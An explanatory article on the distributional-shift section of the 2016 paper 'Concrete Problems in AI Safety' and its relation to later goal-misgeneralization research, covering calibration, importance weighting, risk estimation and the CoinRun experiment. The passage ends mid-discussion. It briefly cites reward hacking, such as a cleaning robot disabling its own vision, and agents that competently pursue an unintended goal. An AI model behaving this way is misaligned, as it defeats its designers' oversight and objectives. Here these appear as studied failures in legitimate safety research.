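# Distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) and the later idea of goal misgeneralization

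## Background: learning from examples, changed conditions and two ways to fail

Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a machine-learning system is trained on and those it meets in use. Statisticians and engineers have long studied it, mostly as a cause of poor accuracy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five research problems in preventing AI accidents. The paper described the danger that a system might make errors in unfamiliar conditions without giving any sign of them. In 2021 and 2022 other researchers described and demonstrated a different failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

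A speech recogniser that learned from clean recordings will often get noisy ones wrong while reporting high confidence. A game-playing agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of every level will still dodge enemies and clear obstacles when the coin is elsewhere, but it will run past the coin to the right-hand end. Distributional shift brings out both failures, but the recogniser has become bad at its task, while the agent runs and jumps as well as before. The section on distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is mostly about failures like the recogniser's. It is less clear whether the section was also a precursor of the later work on failures like the agent's, partly because "precursor" can mean several things.

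### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, designers supply many inputs, each with its correct output, and a training algorithm adjusts a function until its outputs match the correct ones as often as possible. After training on enough photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", the function can label new photographs as well. The algorithm works by improving a score, called the objective function. Dario Amodei gave examples on a podcast whose text Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*: the fraction of words a speech recogniser gets right, the fraction of images a classifier labels correctly, and the probability that a program wins a game of Go.

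Reinforcement learning does without the list of correct outputs. An agent acts in an environment, step by step. At each step it receives an observation and selects an action, after which the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and designers write it so that high totals go with the behaviour they want. The policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses actions. In the standard notation, which Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, it is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of

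$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is usually a number between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less than early ones.

For example, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes. The agent sees a picture of the maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, while every other move gives a reward of −0.1. Training therefore favours policies that go straight to the cross over slower ones.

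Training uses the reward function to adjust the policy. Designers then deploy the policy, but no step of training copies the reward function into it. Designers know that the policy earned high reward in the training mazes, but they cannot know from this alone which features of those mazes it responds to.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both supervised and reinforcement learning as selecting a function from inputs to outputs according to its score on training data. A classifier outputs labels, while a reinforcement-learning agent takes states or histories of observations as inputs and outputs actions. Shah and colleagues can therefore define goal misgeneralization for any learning system, including ones that never receive a reward.

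### When conditions change

The training distribution is the source of the training data and determines how likely each kind of input is to appear. The deployment distribution is the source of the inputs the system receives in use. Amodei and colleagues write these as $p_0$ and $p^*$. A difference between the two is called distributional shift, and inputs unlike those in training are called out-of-distribution.

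The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. The inputs have changed, but the correct label for any given input has not, since a cartoon cat is still a cat. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In the chapter's harder example, the pictures stay exactly the same but the labels swap, so that everything people used to call a cat is now a dog. No method could discover this from the pictures. Protection against distributional shift therefore always rests on some assumption about how the new conditions relate to the old.

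In reinforcement learning, conditions can change at more points. Wibowo and colleagues distinguish five: the state in which an episode starts, how the agent observes the state, how its chosen action is carried out, how the environment responds, and how the environment generates reward. They complain that researchers still use "distributional shift" inconsistently and call a method robust after testing it against only one or two of these changes. In the coin game, the level layout changes but the reward function stays the same.

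Systems also differ in how clearly they signal that an output may be wrong. Many models give each output a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the output is correct. Calibration is how closely these estimates match how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual method of measuring calibration is to sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

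A model's accuracy can fall before its calibration does. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, added noise to recorded sentences at 29 levels and ran them through Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Word errors rose quickly once the noise was stronger than the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio below 0 decibels), but calibration held up until somewhere between −5 and −10 decibels. Until then, Whisper's confidence was still a fair guide to how likely it was to be wrong. Confidence became unreliable in heavier noise, and between −18 and −5 decibels about 11% of all tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong but had a confidence of at least 0.7. The 2016 concern about speech systems therefore still applies to a much newer one, though only in noise that would also trouble a human listener.

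### Proxies

A proxy is something that correlates with the intended goal in training but may not do so later. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease found mainly in older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were harder to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from students on a university campus. A classifier could have distinguished the two groups almost perfectly because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet, exercise and drinking. Youth would have served as a proxy for health. The test would have looked highly accurate on the startup's own data, but it might have wrongly identified healthy older men as having the disease.

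More data of the same kind would not have helped, because in the coin game "go to the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward as long as the coin sits at the right-hand end. Shah and colleagues describe the general situation, called underspecification, with two functions, $f_{\theta_1}$ and $f_{\theta_2}$, that both score well on the training data but disagree on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the algorithm's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, and on accidents such as the random numbers from which training starts.

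### Two ways to fail

An agent in unfamiliar conditions may stop acting sensibly and get stuck, wander or run into things. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this a capability generalization failure and contrast it with the failure of the coin-collecting agent.

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, even though its designers scored it correctly in training. Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind suggested the name, which first appeared in print in 2022. A 2021 version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues called it "objective robustness failure".

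Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean only that the system's behaviour looks like the successful pursuit of some task. They say explicitly that the system need not represent a goal internally or want to reach it.

Maze experiments by Brown and Young suggest that, at least for small agents, goal misgeneralization is more than a rare exception to incompetence in unfamiliar conditions. They trained 108 agents, some to find one kind of object and some to find two kinds in succession, and then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairings. Training had not rewarded a consistent choice between such objects. Yet when Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape tended to matter more than colour. The mazes were of the familiar kind and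 only the objects in them were new, so the agents' skill at finding their way had little reason to break down.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward misspecification, in which the reward function fails to express what the designers want. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by how the system scores when it behaves badly. It scores well if the reward is misspecified, but badly under goal misgeneralization, because the reward function was right and the system is pursuing something else.

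### The 2016 paper

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was written by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley; and John Schulman of OpenAI. The paper is about accidents, which it defines as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. In an accident, the designer had a task in mind, perhaps only loosely defined, and the system built for it did something harmful and unexpected.

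Two bodies of writing lay behind the project. Amodei told the podcast that Conn transcribed that machine-learning researchers had already worked on many of the problems, but in scattered papers that took little notice of one another. Writers from outside the field, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had meanwhile been warning about machines more intelligent than people. Amodei found their work thought-provoking and wanted something closer to the systems that engineers were building or would build within a few years. Amodei and colleagues accordingly proposed experiments for each of their five problems, and illustrated all five with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

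- **Avoiding negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Avoiding reward hacking:** the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it cannot ask people about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** the robot should try out ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
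- **Robustness to distributional shift:** the robot takes strategies it learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they may be dangerous.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where the design process goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective function. Scalable oversight concerns an objective that the designer can evaluate but lacks the resources to evaluate often. In safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is correct, and the harm comes from insufficient or badly chosen training data or from a model too simple for its task. Goal misgeneralization also starts from a correct objective.

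The factory example appears in two versions. In the paper's overview of the five problems, the robot moves from an office to a factory. In the later section, "Robustness to Distributional Change", it moves from a factory to an office with its harsh cleaning materials, as it does in the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah (2016), *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. In both versions, the robot applies old habits in a place where they do harm.

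People close to the paper summarised this fifth problem in similar ways, each with a remedy that starts with noticing that something is unfamiliar. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI asked for image classifiers that indicate "appropriate uncertainty" when they receive new kinds of images. Victoria Krakovna, who had commented on a draft of the paper, wrote of models "able to fail gracefully" far outside their training data, in a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit (Krakovna (2016), *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*). Amodei spoke on the podcast of recognising that data are unlike anything in training and then being suitably cautious.

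The paper had a warm reception. Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of AI safety research, recommended it highly and disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of the project (Karnofsky (2016), *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*).

### Three senses of "precursor"

Calling the 2016 section a precursor of goal misgeneralization may mean that its wording covers the later cases. That standard is fairly easy to meet, because broad wording covers many different failures. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an out-of-distribution failure in its glossary as a failure to perform the intended function on inputs, environments or tasks absent from training. This definition covers both the coin-collecting agent and an agent that walks into a wall. The glossary has a separate entry for goal misgeneralisation.

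A stronger claim is that the 2016 section describes the distinctive feature of the later cases, which is that the system keeps its skill but uses it to pursue the wrong goal. A text could cover every example researchers later found without describing this feature, much as a rule against road accidents covers drunk driving without mentioning alcohol.

The remaining, historical sense is that the later authors built on the earlier text. The other two senses don't establish this, because people can arrive at an idea without taking it from the first work that contained it. Citations give some evidence, though not always what one might expect. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names two sources of misalignment, flawed specifications and goal misgeneralization. It cites Amodei and colleagues for flawed specifications, but only the two 2022 papers for goal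 misgeneralization. Krakovna co-wrote one of those two papers.

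## What the 2016 section asked for: good performance and knowing when performance is bad

Section 7 of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" opens with examples of unfamiliar situations in which people will make mistakes, such as flying an aeroplane, visiting a country with a very different culture or looking after children for the first time. Amodei and colleagues write that a key skill, and often a rare one, is to recognise one's own ignorance instead of assuming that old intuitions will carry over. Machine-learning systems tend to lack this skill, as some of the six authors had seen in speech recognisers they had trained.

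An error is more dangerous when the model is confident in it, because people then have no reason to step in. Hospital staff may never review a diagnosis that the software marks as certain. Engineers also use trained models as safety checks, for example to confirm that a route is clear, and these checks may fail in unfamiliar surroundings without anyone noticing.

### The two requirements

Designers have many labelled examples from the training distribution $p_0$ but few or none from the deployment distribution $p^*$. For example, a company that runs a speech recogniser on customers' calls has the recordings but no correct transcripts, so it can't count the recogniser's mistakes. Amodei and colleagues chose a single shift from $p_0$ to $p^*$ for simplicity. They mention other versions of the problem, such as concept drift, in which the data change while the system is still learning.

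What the company would like to know is the risk, meaning the average loss on deployment data. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, write it as

$$R(\theta) = \mathbf{E}_{x,y \sim p^*}[L(\theta; x, y)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the correct output, and $L$ for the loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Jacob Steinhardt also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the two papers came out in the same month.

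Amodei and colleagues want the model to perform "reasonably" on $p^*$, by which they mean two things:

1. It often performs well on $p^*$.
2. It "knows when it is performing badly", and ideally it then avoids the damage by acting conservatively or asking people for help.

"Knows" here refers to something designers can measure, such as well-calibrated confidence or an accurate estimate of the error rate. This is separate from performing well. A speech recogniser that gets 60% of the words right in a strong accent and reports 60% confidence performs badly, but its confidence score accurately reflects that. A recogniser that gets 95% right and reports 99.9% confidence for every word performs well but gives no hint of where its mistakes are. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" asks for both good performance and this knowledge, while OpenAI's announcement asked for systems that are robust "or at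 least fail gracefully", which makes the knowledge a fallback.

### Reweighting the training data

The first method that the section describes assumes covariate shift, under which the correct output for a given input stays the same:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$$

In that case the training data reflect the correct relation between inputs and outputs, but the inputs appear in the wrong proportions. Designers can correct this with importance weighting, which gives each training example the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ so that inputs more common in deployment than in training count for more. Amodei and colleagues took the method from Shimodaira (2000). *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* showed that this ratio is the best choice of weight when there is plenty of data and the model is too simple to capture the true relation.

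Suppose that a classifier handles two types of input, A and B. It gets 2% of type A wrong and 30% of type B. In training, 90% of inputs are of type A and 10% of type B, so its overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 4.8\%$$

In deployment only 20% of inputs are of type A and 80% are of type B. The classifier is no worse than before on either type, but its error rate is now

$$0.2 \times 2\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 24.4\%$$

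The designers have no labels from deployment, but they can see which types of input arrive. They can therefore weight each A example by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each B example by 0.8/0.1, or 8. The weighted error rate on labelled data from $p_0$ is then 24.4%, the same as in deployment. The designers can also retrain the classifier with these weights. A mistake on a B example then counts 36 times as much as a mistake on an A example, so training emphasizes type B much more.

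Problems arise when type B is rare in training. In the table, the deployment mix and the two error rates are unchanged, and the designers estimate the deployment error from 1,000 labelled examples drawn from $p_0$.

| Share of B in training | Weight of each B example | Expected number of B examples in 1,000 | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 100 | 4.3 points |
| 1% | 80 | 10 | 13.8 points |
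| 0.1% | 800 | 1 | 43.8 points |

In the bottom row, the estimate depends almost entirely on a single example. If the classifier gets it right, the estimated error rate is about 0.4%, and if not, about 80%. The true rate is still 24.4%. If type B never occurs in training, computing the weight requires dividing by zero, so the method gives no estimate. Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of the estimate is very large or even infinite unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close together.

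The weights are hard to find for real inputs. Counting works when there are only two types of input, but it fails for photographs because no two are exactly alike. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) point out that estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other tends to work poorly for inputs with many dimensions. They proposed estimating the ratio directly. Another technique, kernel mean matching, chooses weights that make certain averages over the training data match those over the new data. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) describes it as effective in many problems but prone to high variance, and offers a way to reduce the variance.

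Amodei and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which is that the covariate shift assumption can't be tested because it concerns the correct outputs in deployment, which nobody has seen. If the assumption is false, the reweighted estimate will be wrong but look no different from a correct one, which is the kind of silent failure the method is meant to prevent.

### Models that contain the right answer

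Reweighting may be unnecessary if the model is flexible enough. Suppose the true relation between input and output is a curve and the designers fit a straight line. The best line depends on where along the curve the data lie, so a shift in the inputs requires a new line. If the designers instead fit curves from a family that includes the true one, which statisticians call a well-specified family, the same curve is best wherever the data lie. Sugiyama and colleagues write that covariate shift matters for fitting a model only when the model is misspecified, but they add that very complex models have huge variance.

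If the model family is well specified, the remaining worry is that a finite amount of data will not be enough to identify the right model in it. Amodei and colleagues suggest measuring this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means training several copies of a network on random resamplings of the data. Where the copies' predictions differ, the data do not determine the answer. In 2016 it was unclear whether this would give good estimates of performance outside the training distribution, partly because neural networks violate several of the usual conditions for using the bootstrap.

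Nature may also be more complicated than any family of models the designers choose. Amodei and colleagues consider the extreme case, the family of all Turing machines, which covers everything a computer can compute. Even in this family, a system with finite data can only learn among machines with descriptions up to a certain length, and the machine that describes nature might need a longer one.

Generative models describe how the inputs arise, so designers can replace the covariate shift assumption with another, such as that $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same. For example, at a clinic where 90% of patients with flu and 10% of other patients have a fever, if 5% of all patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 32% chance of having it. If an epidemic raises the share with flu to 40%, that chance rises to about 86%. The probability of flu given a fever has changed,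 so the covariate shift assumption is false here. But the clinic can still work out the new probability without any confirmed diagnoses, because the share of patients with a fever rises from 14% to 42%, and only a flu rate of 40% is consistent with 42%.

The clinic can also partly test this assumption. If 95% of patients had a fever, no flu rate could explain it, and the staff would know something in the model was wrong. Amodei and colleagues count this as an advantage over covariate shift. But generative models are more fragile when the assumptions are slightly off. If some other feverish illness spread through the town, the clinic would mistake it for flu. The paper cites many experiments in which models fitted to unlabelled data in this way did very badly because they were misspecified.

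### Assuming less

A further family of methods takes for granted that designers will never specify everything correctly. They make assumptions about some parts of the distribution and leave the rest open. The paper's example is a form of linear regression:

$$y = \langle w^*, x \rangle + v, \qquad \mathbf{E}[v \mid x] = 0$$

The output $y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs $x$ plus noise $v$. The only assumption about the noise is that it averages zero at every value of $x$, so it may be skewed, or much larger for some inputs than for others.

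This is enough to recover the weights $w^*$. Because the noise averages zero at every $x$, its product with $x$ also averages zero, which gives

$$\mathbf{E}[x\,(y - \langle w^*, x \rangle)] = 0$$

There are as many equations as unknown weights, and designers can estimate the averages from training data. With a single input, the solution is $w^* = \mathbf{E}[xy]/\mathbf{E}[x^2]$. These weights still minimize squared error after the inputs shift, because $\langle w^*, x \rangle$ is the average output for each $x$, however often that $x$ occurs. The assumption that the relation is linear must still hold in the new conditions.

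Economists had developed this idea much further. In the generalised method of moments, they write down equations between averages that their theory implies and solve for the unknown quantities without describing the whole distribution. They also use instrumental variables, which affect the output only by influencing the input. Amodei and colleagues found the approach promising but undeveloped within machine learning. They left open whether it could handle complex situations or would work only for simple ones and yield overcautious predictions.

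### Estimating error without labels

Unsupervised risk estimation also makes only limited assumptions, in this case about the model's errors. It uses a trained model and unlabelled data from $p^*$ to estimate the risk $R(\theta)$. Of the methods in the section, it comes closest to meeting the requirement of knowing when performance is bad. It could work even when the new data look nothing like the training data and the model can't give good answers, since the estimate would then only need to be large.

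It may seem impossible to count mistakes without knowing the right answers, but agreement can stand in for them. Suppose that three classifiers answer the same yes-or-no question from separate evidence. Each is right with probability $a$, whatever the true answer, and their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

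At 90% accuracy, any two of the classifiers agree 82% of the time, and at 70% accuracy they agree 58% of the time, so an engineer who sees agreement drop can infer how far accuracy has dropped. If the three classifiers have different accuracies, the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Two classifiers would give only one equation for two unknowns.

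Steinhardt and Liang extended this idea to a single model whose input divides into three parts, or views, that are independent of one another once the correct answer is known. With the model's parameters held fixed, they require the loss to split up in the same way:

$$L = A(x) - f_1(x_1, y) - f_2(x_2, y) - f_3(x_3, y)$$

Here $f_v$ is the support that view $v$ lends to the answer $y$, and $A$ depends only on the input. For each view they define a matrix $M_v$, whose entry $(i,j)$ is the average support for answer $i$ when the correct answer is $j$. If $\pi_j$ is the share of inputs whose correct answer is $j$, the risk is

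$$R(\theta) = \mathbf{E}[A(x)] - \sum_{j} \pi_j \left[(M_1)_{jj} + (M_2)_{jj} + (M_3)_{jj}\right]$$

The average of $A$ can be computed without labels. To find the rest, Steinhardt and Liang average the views' scores, and the products of scores from pairs and triples of views, over the unlabelled data. Independence determines how these averages depend on $M_v$ and $\pi$, and an algorithm called tensor decomposition solves for $M_v$ and $\pi$. The proof does not require $p^*$ to resemble $p_0$ at all.

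The method cannot detect swapped labels, like those in the cats and dogs example, because classifiers that are right 10% of the time agree as often as classifiers that are right 90% of the time. It picks the label assignment with the lowest risk, which is correct only if the model is still mostly right.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits. To guarantee independent views, they built each image from three pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 normal images and tested it on images in which they had altered the brightness by different amounts from the centre outwards. The method estimated the risk accurately throughout. They also used the estimate to retrain the model without labels. The retrained model did worse than the original when the distortion was small, but under strong distortion it nearly matched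 a model trained on labelled images of the new kind. However, the images were built to satisfy the independence assumption, which does not hold for neighbouring parts of a natural photograph. Steinhardt and Liang call this assumption the most restrictive part of their framework.

Later researchers have tried other assumptions. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists several, including that the designers know how common each correct answer is in the new data, or that the model is still calibrated there. Assuming calibration takes for granted much of what the 2016 section wanted to establish. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), estimating performance on new data is still very difficult, and existing methods mostly rely on rules of thumb about a model's outputs. Those outputs become less trustworthy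 under a shift, which is when designers need the estimate.

### Training on several distributions

The remaining proposal, which is closer to engineering than to statistics, is to train on many distributions at once, in the hope that a model that handles all of them will also handle a new one. Amodei and colleagues report that one of them had seen this approach succeed in speech recognition. They cite *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Amodei's first-author paper on a recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu.

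The Baidu team trained the English version on 11,940 hours of conversational and read-aloud speech, and mixed background noise into 40% of the utterances. They tested it on recordings of people reading sentences on buses, in cafés and in the street. The system got 21.79% of the words wrong, compared with 67.94% for the team's previous system. For speakers with Indian accents, the error rate fell from 45.35% to 22.44%, about the same as for human transcribers. The new system also had a much deeper network, so the improvement cannot all be due to more varied data.

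The error rate in real noise was still more than six times the 3.34% measured when the same speakers read the same sentences without noise. In a separate test on the team's own recordings, ten times as much training data cut errors by about 40% on both ordinary and noisy speech, so the relative gap between them stayed about the same. The researchers suspected that the variety of speakers, rooms and microphones mattered as much as the number of hours, but they lacked the labels to check. These figures measure accuracy and don't show whether the recogniser's confidence fell when it should have.

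Amodei and colleagues thought that even with varied training, designers would have to detect situations the training data had not covered and stress-test the model on distributions substantially different from any in the training set.

### Once a model has detected a shift

One response is to ask a person, but when the output is complicated, such as the full grammatical structure of a sentence, it may be unclear which question to ask. In an emergency, there may also be no time to ask.

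The alternative is to act conservatively. In reachability analysis, engineers find the states from which a known, cautious policy can still bring the system back to safety, and they let the system act freely only in those states. For example, a helicopter may dive as long as it can still pull out. In robust policy improvement, they look for policies that remain good when their model of the environment is somewhat wrong. As far as Amodei and colleagues knew, nobody had yet connected these methods to a detector for unfamiliar conditions.

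Agents can also act to reduce their own uncertainty. A robot in a noisy room could move closer to the person speaking. An agent could try a risky chemical reaction on a small scale first, or practise on accented speech before it needs to understand any. Amodei and colleagues considered this approach exciting and mostly unexplored, perhaps because researchers trained agents in environments too simple to reward it.

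### Counterfactuals and contracts

The section then offers two general ways of thinking about the problem. One is counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened if the world had been different. Suppose doctors have given a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and a hospital wants to know what would happen if every patient took it. The hospital must use data from one distribution to answer a question about another. Statisticians who study cause and effect have worked on such questions for decades, and Amodei and colleagues hoped to borrow their methods, although these did not yet scale to very complex settings.

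The other comes from software engineering, where a contract is a precise statement of what a piece of code will do with any permitted input. Bottou (2015), in *Two big challenges in machine learning*, compared a sorting routine with a trained object recogniser. A programmer can use the sorting routine for a purpose its author never imagined and it will still sort the data, however strange, but a recogniser used that way may output nonsense. An advertised error rate of under 1% refers to one particular test set and is no longer guaranteed once the images change. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Learning*, had similarly warned, from engineering practice, that quick successes with machine learning often lead to very high maintenance costs later.

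Most trained models therefore come with a very weak contract, under which they must perform well only if $p_0$ and $p^*$ are identical. Amodei and colleagues point out that this condition is hard to check and rarely true. Partially specified models offer a better contract, because the two distributions need to match only in the ways the model specifies. Steinhardt and Liang present their theorem as a contract of this kind, under which the estimated error will be close to the true error if the three views are independent.

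### The proposed experiments

The section's main proposed experiment is a speech recogniser that "knows when it is uncertain". Researchers would train a state-of-the-art system on a standard collection of recordings, such as passages read from the *Wall Street Journal*, then test its calibration on noisy speech, accented speech and other unfamiliar recordings. The transcripts would not have to be good, as long as the system's confidence matched their quality and performance on the original data did not suffer.

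Several groups have since tried something similar. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took a recogniser trained on audiobooks and trained a second network to predict whether each transcript was right. When tuned to wrongly accept and wrongly reject transcripts at the same rate, the second network had an error rate of 21.5% on clean audiobooks and 28.4% on telephone calls. They then had the recogniser transcribe unlabelled calls, treated those transcripts as correct, and trained the second network on how closely the recogniser's output for distorted versions of the calls matched them. Combined with some written text in the style of the calls, this lowered the error rate on calls to 22.8%. The improvement required recordings of the new kind, whereas the 2016 challenge was to stay calibrated without them.

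Huo and colleagues' work on Whisper in heavy noise has a similar limit. They trained a small add-on to spot words that were probably wrong despite high confidence and lower the confidence of only those words. Average calibration error fell by 58%, and the share of confidently wrong tokens fell from 11.1% to 6.6%, but the tests used the same kind of artificial noise as the training. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of transfer. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, they trained Whisper itself to output a confidence for each word. Their smallest version did about as well as a standard confidence estimator on familiar data and better on eight unfamiliar datasets.

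Recent speech recognisers still handle some accents worse than others. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) compares recognisers on fourteen English accents. For several recognisers, the word error rate differs by more than ten percentage points between the best and worst accent, and systems with better average accuracy do not reliably have smaller gaps. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), a large version of Whisper added 495 words that nobody had spoken to its transcripts of 511 recordings of Indian-accented speech, about ten times its rate for American accents. Some newer recognisers made far fewer such errors.

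The section's other two proposals are more general. One is a single method that could consistently estimate, or at least bound, a model's performance across tasks as different as speech, vision and sentiment analysis. The other is an environment in which a reinforcement-learning agent has to interpret speech as part of a larger task and use its estimates of its own transcription errors to decide how to act.

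### What the methods measure

Nearly all of these methods compare a model's output with a correct output. Importance weighting is used to estimate how often the model will be wrong in deployment, or to train it to make fewer errors. Bootstrapping measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. Unsupervised risk estimation recovers the average loss from patterns of agreement. Even the proposed experiment with an agent concerns transcription errors. The designers take as given what the agent should do with a correctly understood instruction, and test how well it handles instructions whose transcription is uncertain.

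For a classifier, this covers most of what designers need to know. But an agent acts over many steps, and a single figure for its losses does not show how it failed. Suppose that two agents both miss the coin in nine out of ten rearranged levels, one because it keeps falling into pits and the other because it runs skilfully to the right-hand end. If designers use missed coins as the loss, both agents have the same risk on $p^*$ and both fail the requirement to perform well, so the $p_0$ and $p^*$ formalism can capture the second agent's failure. But none of the methods examines what a policy is trying to achieve, so designers could not use them to learn that the second agent is pursuing something else.

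Reachability analysis is unusual in that it restricts which states a system may enter instead of estimating its errors. It works the same way whatever goal the system is pursuing, so it does not reveal that goal either.

Training on several distributions and then stress-testing the result is a partial exception. If the coin's position varies in training, running to the right-hand end no longer earns full reward. A tester who watches an agent in an unusual level will also see whether it heads purposefully for the wrong place. But Amodei and colleagues recommended the combination to find out whether good performance would carry over to new conditions, and they did not suggest that testers look for a consistent goal behind the failures.

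## Experiments in which capable agents pursued the wrong goal

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues work through an example in which a flight-booking assistant can predict all of a customer's past choices and still have learned the wrong goal. The customer, Alice, has twice picked one flight out of three, and the assistant has to infer her preferences. It scores each flight by taking a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops, and a 1 for a night flight or a 0 for a day flight, then books the flight with the highest score. Training means finding weights that give Alice's pick the highest score each time.

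The weights [−1, −5, −3], which penalize cost, stops and night flying, do this. So do the weights [1, −5, 2], although they reward high prices and night flying.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, Alice's pick | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Choice 1, rejected | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| Choice 1, rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
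| Choice 2, Alice's pick | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| Choice 2, rejected | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Choice 2, rejected | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |

Each rejected flight gives one constraint on the weights, because its score must be lower than that of the flight Alice picked. With $c$, $s$ and $n$ for the weights on cost, stops and night flying, the four constraints are

$$3c - s > 0, \qquad n - s - c > 0, \qquad 3c - s > 0, \qquad n - s + c > 0$$

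Two of the four are identical, and together they don't narrow the weights much. Even the weights [0, −1, 0], which ignore everything except stops, satisfy all four. Alice picked the only direct flight both times, so she never had to choose between two direct flights at different prices, which would have shown whether she minds paying more.

Suppose Alice's next search finds three direct flights: a day flight that costs 3, a day flight that costs 6 and a night flight that costs 9. The weights [−1, −5, −3] give scores of −3, −6 and −12, so the assistant books the cheapest flight. The weights [1, −5, 2] give 3, 6 and 11, so it books the night flight. If the first set describes Alice's real tastes, the night flight is the one she would like least. The test that Shah and colleagues describe ends the same way. With the second set, the assistant compares flights as accurately as before but ranks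 them in the reverse of Alice's order.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues produced the same kind of ambiguity in trained agents. They used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with program-generated levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. In one of these games, CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. The researchers changed the game so that the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then trained a neural network, which saw only the pixels on the screen, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

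They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, but the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way.

An agent moving right will run into many coins by accident, so it is hard to show that it is ignoring them. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The real agent missed it slightly less often than that, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. So the coin may have had a small influence on the agent, but far too little for collecting it to be the agent's goal.

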